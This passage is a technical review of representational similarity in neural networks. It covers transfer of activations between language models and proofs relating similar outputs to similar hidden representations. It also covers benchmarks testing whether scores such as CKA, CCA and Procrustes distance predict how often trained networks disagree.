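The key-and-lock picture suggests that two models could have identical keys for every country and still disagree on every capital. Suppose the donor stores Canberra as the capital of Australia and the recipient stores Sydney. A perfect swap would give the recipient a perfect key for "Australia", but the recipient would use it to retrieve its own answer, "Sydney". Excluding facts that only one model gets right makes sense for testing the keys, but it removes these cases.

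One further result, from Cheng and colleagues, does involve disagreement between the models. They looked at facts that a recipient seems to store but fails to recall, which they call dark memories. Giving the recipient the donor's rotated activations recovered 18% of these facts. In those cases, the models had disagreed because the recipient's early layers built a poor key for an answer already in its weights. The swap didn't remove the disagreement in the other 82%.

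#### Do networks share nearly all their neurons?

Two days after *Plato's Key* appeared, Trask (2026) drew a far larger conclusion from it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated*. He writes that AI companies may be spending billions to recreate neurons, 99.99% of which they had already made in earlier training runs. From this he infers that training could become much cheaper, that AI progress will probably level off when there are no new concepts left to gather, and that understanding the insides of networks is probably a solvable problem. All of this depends, he says, on the hypothesis being true, although his title calls it validated.

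*Plato's Key* doesn't support the figure of 99.99%. The experiment swaps one layer's activations at a single word and doesn't count neurons. If two networks shared their neurons, reordering the units would be enough to translate between them. A rotation blends all of the donor's units into each of the recipient's, so it can succeed even when no single unit in one network resembles any unit in the other. The success rate of 41% against 55% is also well short of near-identity, on facts chosen because both models already knew them. The results support a narrower claim, that language models from different companies represent the subjects of well-known facts in a similar enough arrangement for one model to use another's.

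#### Transfer between different architectures

A smaller study suggests that the success of stitching depends on the models and the method. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small neural networks to convert one model's middle-layer activations into another's. Three of the models read text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B), and the fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads in both directions. For each of 20 held-out questions, he checked whether the converted activations were closer to the target model's activations for that question than to its activations for any other. They were for 45% to 50% of questions in the three pairs of left-to-right models, compared with 5% by chance. Converting from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

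He then inserted the converted activations into the target model while it answered an empty prompt. A trial succeeded if the resulting text was closest, in the target model's own activations, to the question the inserted activations had come from. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, 23.3% of trials succeeded, compared with none when he inserted activations from the wrong question. The two pairs with Mistral-7B as the target never succeeded, although the conversion into Mistral's activations had looked just as good in the previous test. Good alignment of activations therefore did not predict whether the target model could use them.

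The positive result rests on 7 successes in 30 trials and is only just statistically significant. The failures could come from the choice of layer, his use of compressed models, or the place where he inserted the activations. *Plato's Key* tested which layers worked best and swapped activations at the word where models look up facts, which gave transfer a much better chance. The standard for "transfer" can also be loose. After receiving the activations for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle, which is close enough to count as a success in this kind of test but would count as a disagreement in a comparison of the two models' answers.

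## What can be proved about outputs and representations

In experiments so far, researchers have found networks whose representational similarity scores do not match how much their predictions agree. A few lines of algebra prove that such networks must exist.

A two-layer linear network, the simplest network with a hidden layer, multiplies the input x by a matrix W1 to get the hidden activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix W2, so the output is W2W1x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W1 with GW1 and W2 with W2G⁻¹ gives a second network. G⁻¹ and G cancel, as in Raghu and colleagues' argument for CCA, so the two networks have the same output on every possible input. But the second network's hidden activations are G times those of the first.

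Suppose the hidden layer has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and G multiplies the first unit by a and leaves the others unchanged. The linear CKA between the old and new hidden layers is (a² + 99) / (10 × √(a⁴ + 99)).

| a | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance, normalised | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1 |

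CKA cannot fall below 1/√p here, where p is the number of features, so its minimum is 0.1 with 100 features and 0.01 with 10,000. CCA stays at 1 because invertible linear maps don't change it.

CCA has no such protection against the reverse problem, in which networks have the same representations but different outputs, as in the example of the cat-and-dog classifier with swapped outputs. If two networks have the same W1, but one has the readout W2 and the other has −W2, every similarity score computed from their hidden layers is perfect, but their outputs have opposite signs.

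Neither construction requires a linear network. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the rescaling example still works. Changing the readout works in any network. It is harder to determine which of the many networks with the same outputs training will produce.

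### Four families of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived all the optimal solutions for a two-layer linear network trained to minimise squared error. There are more of them than G alone would suggest, because the hidden layer can also carry input directions that vary in the training data but don't matter for the task, and directions that never vary there at all, as long as the readout ignores or cancels whatever would interfere with the task.

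They single out four families within this set. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

| Family | What it minimises besides training error | Table of similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | nothing | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | size of the overall map W2W1 | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | size of the hidden activations plus size of W2 | unique |
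| Minimum weight-norm solutions | size of W1 plus size of W2 | unique |

Braun and colleagues showed how little the first two families constrain hidden representations, using a task in which the network learns where each item belongs in a tree of categories. They found a perfect solution whose hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. Its similarity table is highly structured but unrelated to the tree. They call such representations task-agnostic. In the last two families, the training data determine the similarity table completely, and they call these representations task-specific. The minimum representation-norm table reflects the tree, and the minimum weight-norm table reflects a mixture of the tree and the similarities between the raw inputs.

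Within each of the last two families, the hidden representation of the training inputs can vary only by a rotation, and CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are all invariant to rotation. This helps to settle the older argument about invariance. Raghu and colleagues were right that an invertible map leaves the function intact, and the general solutions include all such maps. But if training favours small weights or small activations, Kornblith and colleagues' choice of rotations describes the remaining freedom better.

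Braun and colleagues then simulated random walks through the families, changing the weights continuously while keeping the training error at its minimum. RSA scores involving a task-agnostic network fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks were stable, but a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start of a walk soon became inaccurate, although the network's function had not changed.

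The paper also tests linear regression from one network's activations to another's, a common way to compare networks with brains. Prediction accuracy depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others best because they retain directions that the task doesn't need. Predicting a task-agnostic network from a task-specific one gave the worst results, even when both computed the same function.

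### Why noise in the weights matters

If so many solutions are equally good, it is odd that trained networks and brains so often have representations that reflect the task. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage of these representations that could explain why they are common.

Better performance on new data does not determine the hidden representation of a two-layer linear network, because error on new inputs depends only on the overall map W2W1, and the network can keep that map while changing its hidden layer. Robustness to input noise also depends only on this map. It favours the least-squares solutions, which still allow almost any hidden representation.

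Noise in the weights is different because it affects the two layers separately. The network multiplies an error in W2 by the hidden activations and an error in W1 by W2. If the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected extra error depends on the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared weights in W2. The minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this sum, so only they are the most robust to weight noise. In the rescaling example, suppose a unit starts with an activation of 1 and a readout weight of 1. After rescaling by a, it contributes a² + 1/a² to the sum, which is 2 when a is 1 and 100.01 when a is 10. The outputs are identical in both cases, but the network is much more sensitive to weight noise when a is 10.

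This result applies to networks that are as robust as possible. The representations of networks that are only fairly robust can still differ somewhat, and the theorem doesn't limit how low the CKA between two such networks could be.

The nonlinear simulations show that much of this freedom exists outside linear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label stayed the same for every training image. The outputs could still change as long as the top label did not, so they added a stricter test with four changes that keep the outputs exactly the same on the training data or everywhere:

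- rescaling units, as in the example above
- adding units that have arbitrary incoming weights but no influence on the output
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
- changing the weights on input pixels, or combinations of pixels, that never vary in the data

Changes like these were enough to replace the task's similarity table with an unrelated one. The first three made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, though duplication had a smaller effect because the copies' errors partly averaged out. The fourth made it more sensitive to noise in the inputs. Without noise, none of them affected test error.

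These simulations match the linear theory, but they test only a few constructed alternatives and don't prove that the most robust nonlinear network has a unique similarity table. Braun and colleagues note that nobody has a full description of the solutions for general nonlinear networks. The unaltered network, trained from small initial weights, had a task-specific representation, so ordinary training did not produce an elephant pattern by itself.

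### Does training choose the aligned solutions?

Braun and colleagues deliberately left out how training reaches a solution. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, start from the same freedom to insert G but include the training process, and they reach a far more optimistic result. They study deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in finite steps using small random batches of data. To a first approximation, this minimises the training error plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient. Inserting G leaves the error unchanged but changes the gradients, so the second term selects particular solutions.

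They prove that almost all perfect solutions are unaligned, but those with the smallest gradients are all perfectly aligned. In these aligned solutions, every layer of one network has the same similarity table as every layer of the other, up to an overall scale. This holds even if the networks differ in width and depth, and even if one received the inputs after an invertible linear transformation.

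The proof needs several idealised conditions, which the paper lists. The result fails under any of the following: weight decay, which penalises large weights; gradient descent in infinitely small steps; a linear transformation of the labels; or training data in which each network sees some features of its own. The errors in the labels must also be independent of the inputs. The weight decay result is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that minimum weight-norm solutions have a unique similarity table, because that table depends on the form of the inputs. Two networks would therefore match if trained on the same data, but not if trained on differently transformed versions of it.

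*Contravariance Theory* gives another reason to expect alignment, this time for nonlinear networks. If two ReLU networks are related by a linear map both before and after a nonlinearity, every unit that the task uses must match a single unit in the other network, up to scale. This is because each unit has a kink at zero, which a linear map can't remove or move to another unit. If a layer has 100 units and the task can't be solved with fewer than 80, at least 80 must match. A second theorem extends linear agreement at the last layer back through the earlier layers.

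The paper concludes that for hard enough tasks, the choice of similarity measure matters little. This requires networks with few spare units, and it doesn't account for scale, at least for CKA. The theorem's definition of strong alignment allows matching ReLU units to differ in scale, so the example with 100 features meets it even though its CKA approaches 0.1.

### When equal outputs force similar representations

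For the last hidden layer, there is a partial converse to the argument about G. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (the sum of the same expression over all labels)

Here f(x) is the last hidden layer's activations, and g(y) is the list of weights for label y. The family includes many image classifiers. It also includes language models that predict the next token, where each token in the vocabulary is a label.

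Earlier work had shown that if two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every label on every input, an invertible linear map relates their last hidden layers. This result requires the models to use all the dimensions of that layer, which is possible only with more labels than dimensions. Language models have far more, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a layer width in the thousands at most. Under these conditions, the two layers can differ only by G, so mean CCA must be 1, although CKA can still be low.

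Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so Nielsen and colleagues studied models whose probabilities are only close. They measured closeness with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which the usual training loss reduces, and proved that it can be arbitrarily small while the models' representations remain far from linearly related.

In two dimensions, the construction places the labels' weight vectors evenly around a circle, with each input's activations pointing roughly towards its own label. A second model has the labels' positions shuffled, and each input moves with its label. Both models assign the same label to every input, but if "cat" is next to "dog" in the first model and next to "truck" in the second, there may be no linear map that turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the weight vectors leaves the activations unchanged but raises the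 probability each model gives its first choice. The probabilities of all the other labels shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between the two models' output probabilities.

| Length of the weight vectors | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it weights each label by its probability. If one model gives "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a cat picture and another gives it one in a billion, the divergence rises by less than 0.00001. But the position of the activations depends on the logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by 6.9.

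The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. Mean CCA was 0.55, although the test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. This resembles the shuffled circle, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical. The pair therefore shows only that models with similar test losses can arrange their classes differently. Two units are also very few for ten classes.

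#### Distances that do give a guarantee

To fix this, they propose a distance based on log-probabilities, so that unlikely labels count too. Roughly, it compares each label's log-probability with that of a reference label, rescales these values within each model, and measures how much the two models' values differ across inputs and labels, taking the worst case. If this distance is at most ε and the layer has M units, the dissimilarity between the representations, after each is expressed in terms of its own readout, is at most 2Mε.

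Since that dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). With two units, the threshold is 0.25, well below the distance of about 1.55 between the two CIFAR-10 models. With 1,000 units, the threshold would be 0.0005. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations, even where the bound was too loose to explain why.

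Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this with a simpler distance. They compare the logits, the raw scores f(x) · g(y) before the conversion to probabilities, and take the root of the average squared difference, d. They prove that

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

where m is the number of units and μ is the smallest variance among the m main directions of the first model's logits. With 10 units, μ = 1 and d² = 0.5, mean CCA must be at least 0.95. If the smallest direction has a variance of only 0.01, the same d² guarantees nothing. As with CKA, the low-variance directions are the problem.

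If every label has a probability of at least τ, the KL divergence limits this distance d through the bound d² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL. But when τ and the KL divergence are both 0.001, the bound allows d² to be as high as 191. Nielsen and colleagues show that a bound of this kind can't be much tighter.

The difference matters when a small "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". In one experiment, teachers learned to predict both a bird's class and an attribute, such as crest colour, with 33 possible values from generated images. Students of the same design then learned to imitate only the teacher's class outputs, with a loss based on either the KL divergence or the logits.

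| Model | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of a linear classifier on attribute | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right 3% of the time, so the KL student had kept almost no information about it that a linear classifier could read. It still identified the bird's class as accurately as the teacher. Even the best student lost 17 points on the attribute despite a mean CCA of 0.99. The study reports accuracy but not how often student and teacher chose the same class, and the last hidden layer had only ten units. It is not known whether the same happens in large language models, and the theory does not yet cover earlier layers.

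Similar representations do not guarantee identical outputs either. Mean CCA can be 1 for both the activations and the label weights while the outputs differ, because CCA can align the activations with one linear map and the weights with another. Nielsen and colleagues built a dissimilarity measure that is zero if and only if the outputs are identical. It uses the readout to fix the map between the two hidden layers.

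### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, which seems to contradict all this. Their argument depends on what a readout can extract.

Consider a hidden layer with two independent features, each +1 or −1, and a label that says whether the two have the same sign. Together, the features determine the label completely, but a linear readout can't do better than guessing. So Almudévar and Ortega use usable information, which depends on a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear ones:

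usable information = lowest loss without the representation − lowest loss with it

The loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes giving the correct label a low probability, and both minimums are over predictors in V. In the example, the usable information is zero for linear predictors and log 2 (about 0.69) for a small neural network that can multiply the two features.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that stitching can measure how much usable information a representation Z2 adds to Z1. Their result applies when V contains only the second network's fixed readout, alone or preceded by any allowed stitching map. The added information then equals the lowest loss of the stitched network minus the second network's own loss, or zero if stitching improves the loss. For example, if the second network has a loss of 0.25 and the best stitched version has a loss of 0.40, Z2 adds 0.15 of usable information.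 In practice, training may not find the best map, so the measured gap is an estimate.

A gap of zero in one direction shows only that Z1 contains all the information about the label that Z2 does, so the score is the smaller of the two directions' ratios of stitched to original accuracy. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, the two directions often gave similar results, but they differed greatly for a substantial share of pairs.

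#### Two meanings of the same claim

Almudévar and Ortega call two representations representationally similar when they hold the same information about the input. Two such representations must also hold the same information about any label that depends only on the input, because that label can't contain more information than the input does. Representations can hold the same information about one label without being representationally similar, because two networks can keep everything relevant to that label and discard different irrelevant details.

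Braun and colleagues, however, report that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions. The two constructions from the start of this section show why both findings can be right.

| | Hidden layer rescaled by G | Same hidden layer, readouts W2 and −W2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | identical | opposite |
| Linear CKA | can approach 0.1 | 1 |
| Information about any label | equal | equal |

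In Braun and colleagues' terms, the two networks in the first column compute the same function with different representations, and the two in the second compute different functions with the same representation. Under Almudévar and Ortega's definitions, both pairs are similar in representation and in function. The first pair qualifies because G is invertible, so rescaling destroys no information, and the second because its networks share a hidden layer. The second pair's opposite outputs don't affect this result, because "functional similarity" here depends on ideal readouts rather than the networks' actual ones.

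The implication also holds only in the exact case, and small departures can break it. For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega score representational similarity by how much of each representation's variance a map from the other can explain, again taking the smaller of the two directions. In the four-input example, the version of B that lost the label still explains 99% of A's variance and scores 0.99, but it is right on only half the inputs. Among their own classifiers, nearly every pair with a score close to 1 also had a stitched accuracy above 95% of the original, probably because training on the labels gives the relevant directions a lot of variance. CKA closely tracked this score in simple fully connected networks (R² = 0.94), but they describe CKA as an empirical proxy.

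Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, also compare possible readouts, but they average over random labels instead of using the ideal readouts for one label. Their derivation explains why CKA and CCA disagree about the rescaled layer. CKA corresponds to fitting linear readouts with a penalty on large weights, so the readouts rely on the enlarged unit, which needs only a small weight. CCA corresponds to a penalty on large outputs, which stays the same when a unit is rescaled and its readout weight is adjusted to compensate. They also give a formula for the label on which the two sets of readouts agree least. Agreement on that label is a more cautious measure than the average for someone who doesn't know in advance which property will matter.

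### Bounding the stitching error

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* offers a guarantee that does tolerate small differences. Suppose R is the second network's own mean squared error. Let A be the mean squared error left after the best linear prediction of its activations from the first network's, and let κ be the most that its late layers can magnify a change in their input. With a linear stitching map, the paper's bound on the stitched network's error can be rearranged as

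√(stitched error) ≤ √R + κ√A

With R = 0.04, A = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. If κ is 10, the bound rises to 1.44, which for many tasks would be worse than the error of a constant guess. Deep networks can greatly magnify small changes, so the bound's usefulness depends on how smooth the late layers are. The bound also assumes a squared-error loss, whereas most classifiers train with cross-entropy.

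The paper presents this as a bound by kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, but the quantity A is the remaining error of a regression, in the units of the second network's activations, rather than 1 minus the CKA score. In the four-input example, CKA between network A and the version of B without the label is 0.99995, while the regression error is 1, because that version of B can't predict the small feature s at all. If the correct outputs are +1 and −1, network A's own error is zero and κ is 1, so the bound allows a stitched error of 1. The stitched network's error is exactly 1, since it outputs 0 for every input.

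When the second network's remaining layers are a linear readout, the paper shows that the stitched error measures only how well a linear readout can perform on the first network's activations. The stitching map and the readout combine into one linear map, which can be trained freely. Stitching just before the output is therefore the same as training a linear probe on the first network, which helps explain why Smith and colleagues could stitch ten random clusters into the late layers of a classifier.

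One step of the proof concerns agreement as well as accuracy. It shows that the outputs of the stitched network and the second network differ by at most κ²A in mean squared error, so a small A guarantees that these two networks have similar outputs. But the stitched network uses the second network's late layers, and the first network's own readout doesn't appear in the formula.

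## Do similarity scores predict disagreement among trained networks?

Proofs can show that similar representations and matching predictions need not occur together, but not how often one occurs without the other in networks trained in the usual way. To find out, researchers collect many networks, score how similar each pair's representations are, measure how differently the pair behaves, and check whether pairs with less similar representations tend to behave more differently.

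Researchers compare rankings because similarity scores and disagreement rates have different units and may not be linearly related. Suppose four pairs of networks have CKA scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and disagree on 3%, 5%, 4% and 9% of inputs. From most to least alike, the pairs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by CKA and 1, 3, 2, 4 by disagreement. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between these two lists of ranks, which is 0.8 here. Researchers usually set the sign so that a positive value means networks with more similar representations also behave more alike.

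Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show how often two networks with a CKA of 0.95 will disagree, because it depends only on the order of the pairs. The correlation would still be 0.8 if the four pairs disagreed on 0.3%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.9% of inputs. It also depends heavily on which networks are in the collection.

### Accuracy as the measure of behaviour

Ding and colleagues used this method in 2021 for their main benchmark. They took the most accurate representation in each collection as the reference, then checked whether representations further from it also had a larger gap in accuracy. An inaccurate reference would have made the comparison harder to interpret, because two networks can be equally inaccurate while making different mistakes.

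"Accuracy" meant either the accuracy of a probe or the network's own accuracy on data unlike its training data. The benchmark has 30,480 examples, but each example combines a representation with a behaviour, so there are far fewer networks than that. About 87% of the examples come from one subtask, which combines 100 image classifiers, 14 layers and 19 kinds of image corruption, such as added noise. The Spearman correlations for most of the subtasks were:

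| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: seed and layer | probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | probe: sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | accuracy on trick sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
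| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifiers: seed and layer | probe: CIFAR-100 classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | |
| Image classifiers: seed | accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | |

PWCCA has no results for images because the layers had more units than there were inputs. Procrustes distance was the most consistent of the three measures, though its lead was small. It averaged 0.58 over the language subtasks, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

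The trick-sentence subtask compared 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the further training that taught them to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on trick pairs ranged from 0% to nearly 60%. The sentences in a trick pair share words but not meaning. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but doesn't imply it. All three measures tracked the difference in accuracy on trick pairs, even though Ding and colleagues computed the scores on ordinary sentences only. A similarity score can therefore pick up a difference in behaviour that doesn't show up on a normal test set. PWCCA did best and CKA worst, and the gaps were statistically significant at most layers.

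None of the measures did well when both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed varied, or when image classifiers were tested on corrupted images. On numerical reasoning, the correlations were indistinguishable from chance at most layers. Ding and colleagues published these subtasks as a challenge set for future measures. They suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little for a measure to rank the models, or that two sources of randomness at once are harder to account for.

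All of these results concern differences in accuracy, which are a poor proxy for disagreement. Two equally accurate networks can fail on different inputs, but the benchmark would count it as an error if a score reflected this.

### Ten networks that differ only in seed

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (such as research papers linked by citations, which the network sorts by topic). One of its six tests directly examines disagreement, using ten networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. Each measure scores the last hidden layers of all 45 pairs, and the test computes the Spearman correlation between these scores and the pairs' disagreement rates. It also correlates the scores with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the networks'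 probabilities as well as their top answers.

The comparison uses the last hidden layer because each network's predictions come directly from it. But the two networks in a pair have different readouts, so some of their disagreement may be unrelated to their activations, and no measure of activations could predict that part.

The benchmark has 30 combinations of architecture and dataset. Averaging the published correlations with the disagreement rate over the combinations in each domain gives:

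| Measure | Graphs (10) | Text (6) | Images (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| RSA | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| SVCCA | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Topology divergence | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

No measure is best on graphs, images and text alike. CKA is the best of these five on text but mediocre elsewhere, while neighbour overlap is the best on images but nearly useless on text. Procrustes distance, the most consistent measure in the earlier benchmark, averages 0.20 on graphs and 0.15 on images. For readers who care most about differences in output, Klabunde and colleagues recommend RSA for graphs, neighbour overlap for images and, for text, distance correlation, a relative of CKA that uses distances between inputs. Even at the best average here, 0.38, the similarity ranking accounts for only about 14% of the variation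 in the disagreement ranking.

The correlations also varied widely around their averages. CKA's correlation with disagreement was significantly positive in 11 of the 30 combinations and significantly negative in one. The negative correlation, −0.31, was for ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), where pairs of networks with more similar representations disagreed more often. Procrustes distance gave −0.36 for the same networks. The other 18 results were compatible with no relationship. The count of 11 positive results may be too high, because the 45 pairs share only ten networks. One odd network affects nine pairs, but a standard significance test treats those pairs as independent.

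The correlation also depends on how disagreement is measured. Over seven image architectures trained on CIFAR-100, CKA had an average correlation of 0.52 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence but only 0.26 with the disagreement rate. On ImageNet-100, which also has 100 classes but larger photographs, both averages were below 0.1. For BERT models judging whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was 0.30 with the divergence and −0.01 with the disagreement rate. One possible reason is that networks can differ in confidence while predicting the same class, and their activations may reflect confidence more closely than they reflect the predicted class.

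#### Topology divergence

Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues proposed the last measure in the table, topology divergence, in *Representation Topology Divergence* (2022) and, according to Klabunde and colleagues, tested it against disagreement in individual predictions. The method treats each input as a point and builds a graph for one network by joining any two points whose activations are closer than some distance α. As α grows from zero, isolated points merge into clusters until all of them form one. A second graph joins two points if they are closer than α in either network. Topology divergence is the total length of the ranges of α over which the two graphs have different numbers of clusters, averaged over the two choices of network for the first graph.

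In the four-input example, inputs 1 and 2 merge in network A when α reaches 2, as do inputs 3 and 4, and the two clusters join at 20. In the version of B that lost the label, the same pairs merge at α = 0 because their activations are identical, so the graphs differ only for α between 0 and 2. This difference counts in only one of the two directions that the divergence averages, so the divergence is 1. The version of B that makes the same predictions as A instead pairs input 1 with 4 and input 2 with 3. Joining points that are close in either network links all four inputs once α reaches 2, while A alone has two clusters until 20, so the divergence is 18. Like CKA, topology divergence rates the network that lost the label as far more similar to A.

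Its average correlation with disagreement among networks that differed only in random seed was low in every domain, though the correlation reached 0.48 for one graph architecture and 0.92 for one image architecture. Nearly every measure did well in the setting that produced the 0.92.

### Better results with more varied networks

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, found a much closer link. They compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. The models included convolutional networks and Transformers, models trained with and without labels, and some with random weights. The datasets ranged from silhouettes and stylised versions of ordinary photographs to faces and flowers.

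For each dataset, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output, and recorded its predictions on new images. They then compared the predictions of every pair of models in several ways, including error consistency and whether the two models confused the same classes. Finally, they correlated these behavioural similarities with the models' representational similarities.

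Procrustes distance had an average correlation of 0.70 with behaviour, linear CKA 0.66 and RSA 0.53. Linear predictivity, which scores a regression from one network's activations to the other's, reached only 0.30, and CCA 0.22. Bo and colleagues think regression is too flexible, since a trained network can predict an untrained network's activations quite well. They also found that the behavioural measures agreed with one another much more (average correlation 0.85) than the representational ones did (0.58), so the choice of similarity score affects the conclusion more than the choice of behavioural measure does.

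Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also found a positive result in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). For each set of three pictures, they took the two with the most similar activations in a vision model and counted the third as that model's odd one out. Across a varied set of models, pairs of models with a higher CKA had the same odd one out more often. A correlation is easier to get here than with class labels, because the choice comes directly from the activations. CKA compares the same similarities between inputs, so the experiment mostly shows that CKA summarises them well.

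Bo and colleagues' results don't have this problem, because a trained probe can use a small direction that barely affects the similarity between inputs. But the probes were new, so the study measured agreement between probes on two models rather than between the models' own predictions. This measure combines task information with prediction agreement.

The untrained networks may also account for much of the correlation. Bo and colleagues measured how well each score separates trained from untrained networks using d′, the distance between the averages of two groups divided by the spread within them. Procrustes distance, which tracked behaviour best, also separated these groups best, with a d′ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for CCA and 0.55 for linear predictivity. The behavioural measures also separated them easily, with a d′ of at least 1.68, but none exceeded 0.61 when separating convolutional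 networks from Transformers.

If the set contained one untrained version of each of the four architectures the paper lists, 66 of the 171 pairs included at least one untrained network. A readout is usually much less accurate on an untrained network's activations than on a trained network's, and two classifiers with very different accuracies must disagree often. A measure could therefore do well by separating trained from untrained networks, even if it did not rank the 105 pairs of trained networks correctly. Bo and colleagues say they did not fully explore finer differences, such as those between random initialisations.

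### Is it the recipe or the range of behaviour?

These results suggest that similarity scores can tell very different networks apart but can't rank networks from a single training recipe. In another ReSi benchmark test that supports this, Klabunde and colleagues trained three groups of five image classifiers on photographs with a coloured dot. The dot's colour always indicated the class for the first group, did so in 75% of images for the second, and was random for the third. The researchers checked whether each measure scored pairs from the same group as more alike than pairs from different groups, on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and guessing would give about 0.29. On ImageNet-100, CKA reached 1.00 for six of the seven architectures and 0.87 for the other. Among ImageNet-100 networks that differed only in seed, CKA's average correlation with disagreement was 0.06.

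Some of the evidence doesn't fit. In the BERT experiment with trick sentences, the models came from one recipe, yet the correlations were only around 0.5. Klabunde's group also ran the shortcut test on BERT, using an added token that revealed each sentence's sentiment, and CKA scored only 0.38, not far above guessing. The networks clearly differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, but they also came from different pretraining runs, and the differences between runs may have hidden the shortcut's effect.

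A better explanation is how much behaviour varies across the collection. Suppose a score reflects the real difference in behaviour between two networks plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the real differences have a standard deviation of 3 across the collection, the correlation between score and behaviour is 3/√(3² + 1²) = 0.95. If they have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.3/√(0.3² + 1²) = 0.29, even though the score is equally accurate. Training with different seeds usually produces a narrow range of behaviour, but the trick sentences were an exception.

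The 0.92 for topology divergence probably has the same cause. It comes from ViT-L/32, a large vision Transformer, on CIFAR-100, where CKA's correlation with disagreement was also high, at 0.80. CKA's correlation with the difference in accuracy was 0.90 there, compared with 0.05 for the same architecture on ImageNet-100. One or more of the ten training runs probably went much worse than the others, which any reasonable measure would detect. However, for a smaller version of this Transformer on CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.52 with disagreement and −0.17 with the difference in accuracy. Scores can therefore sometimes track disagreement between networks of similar accuracy, but these results don't show how to predict when they will.

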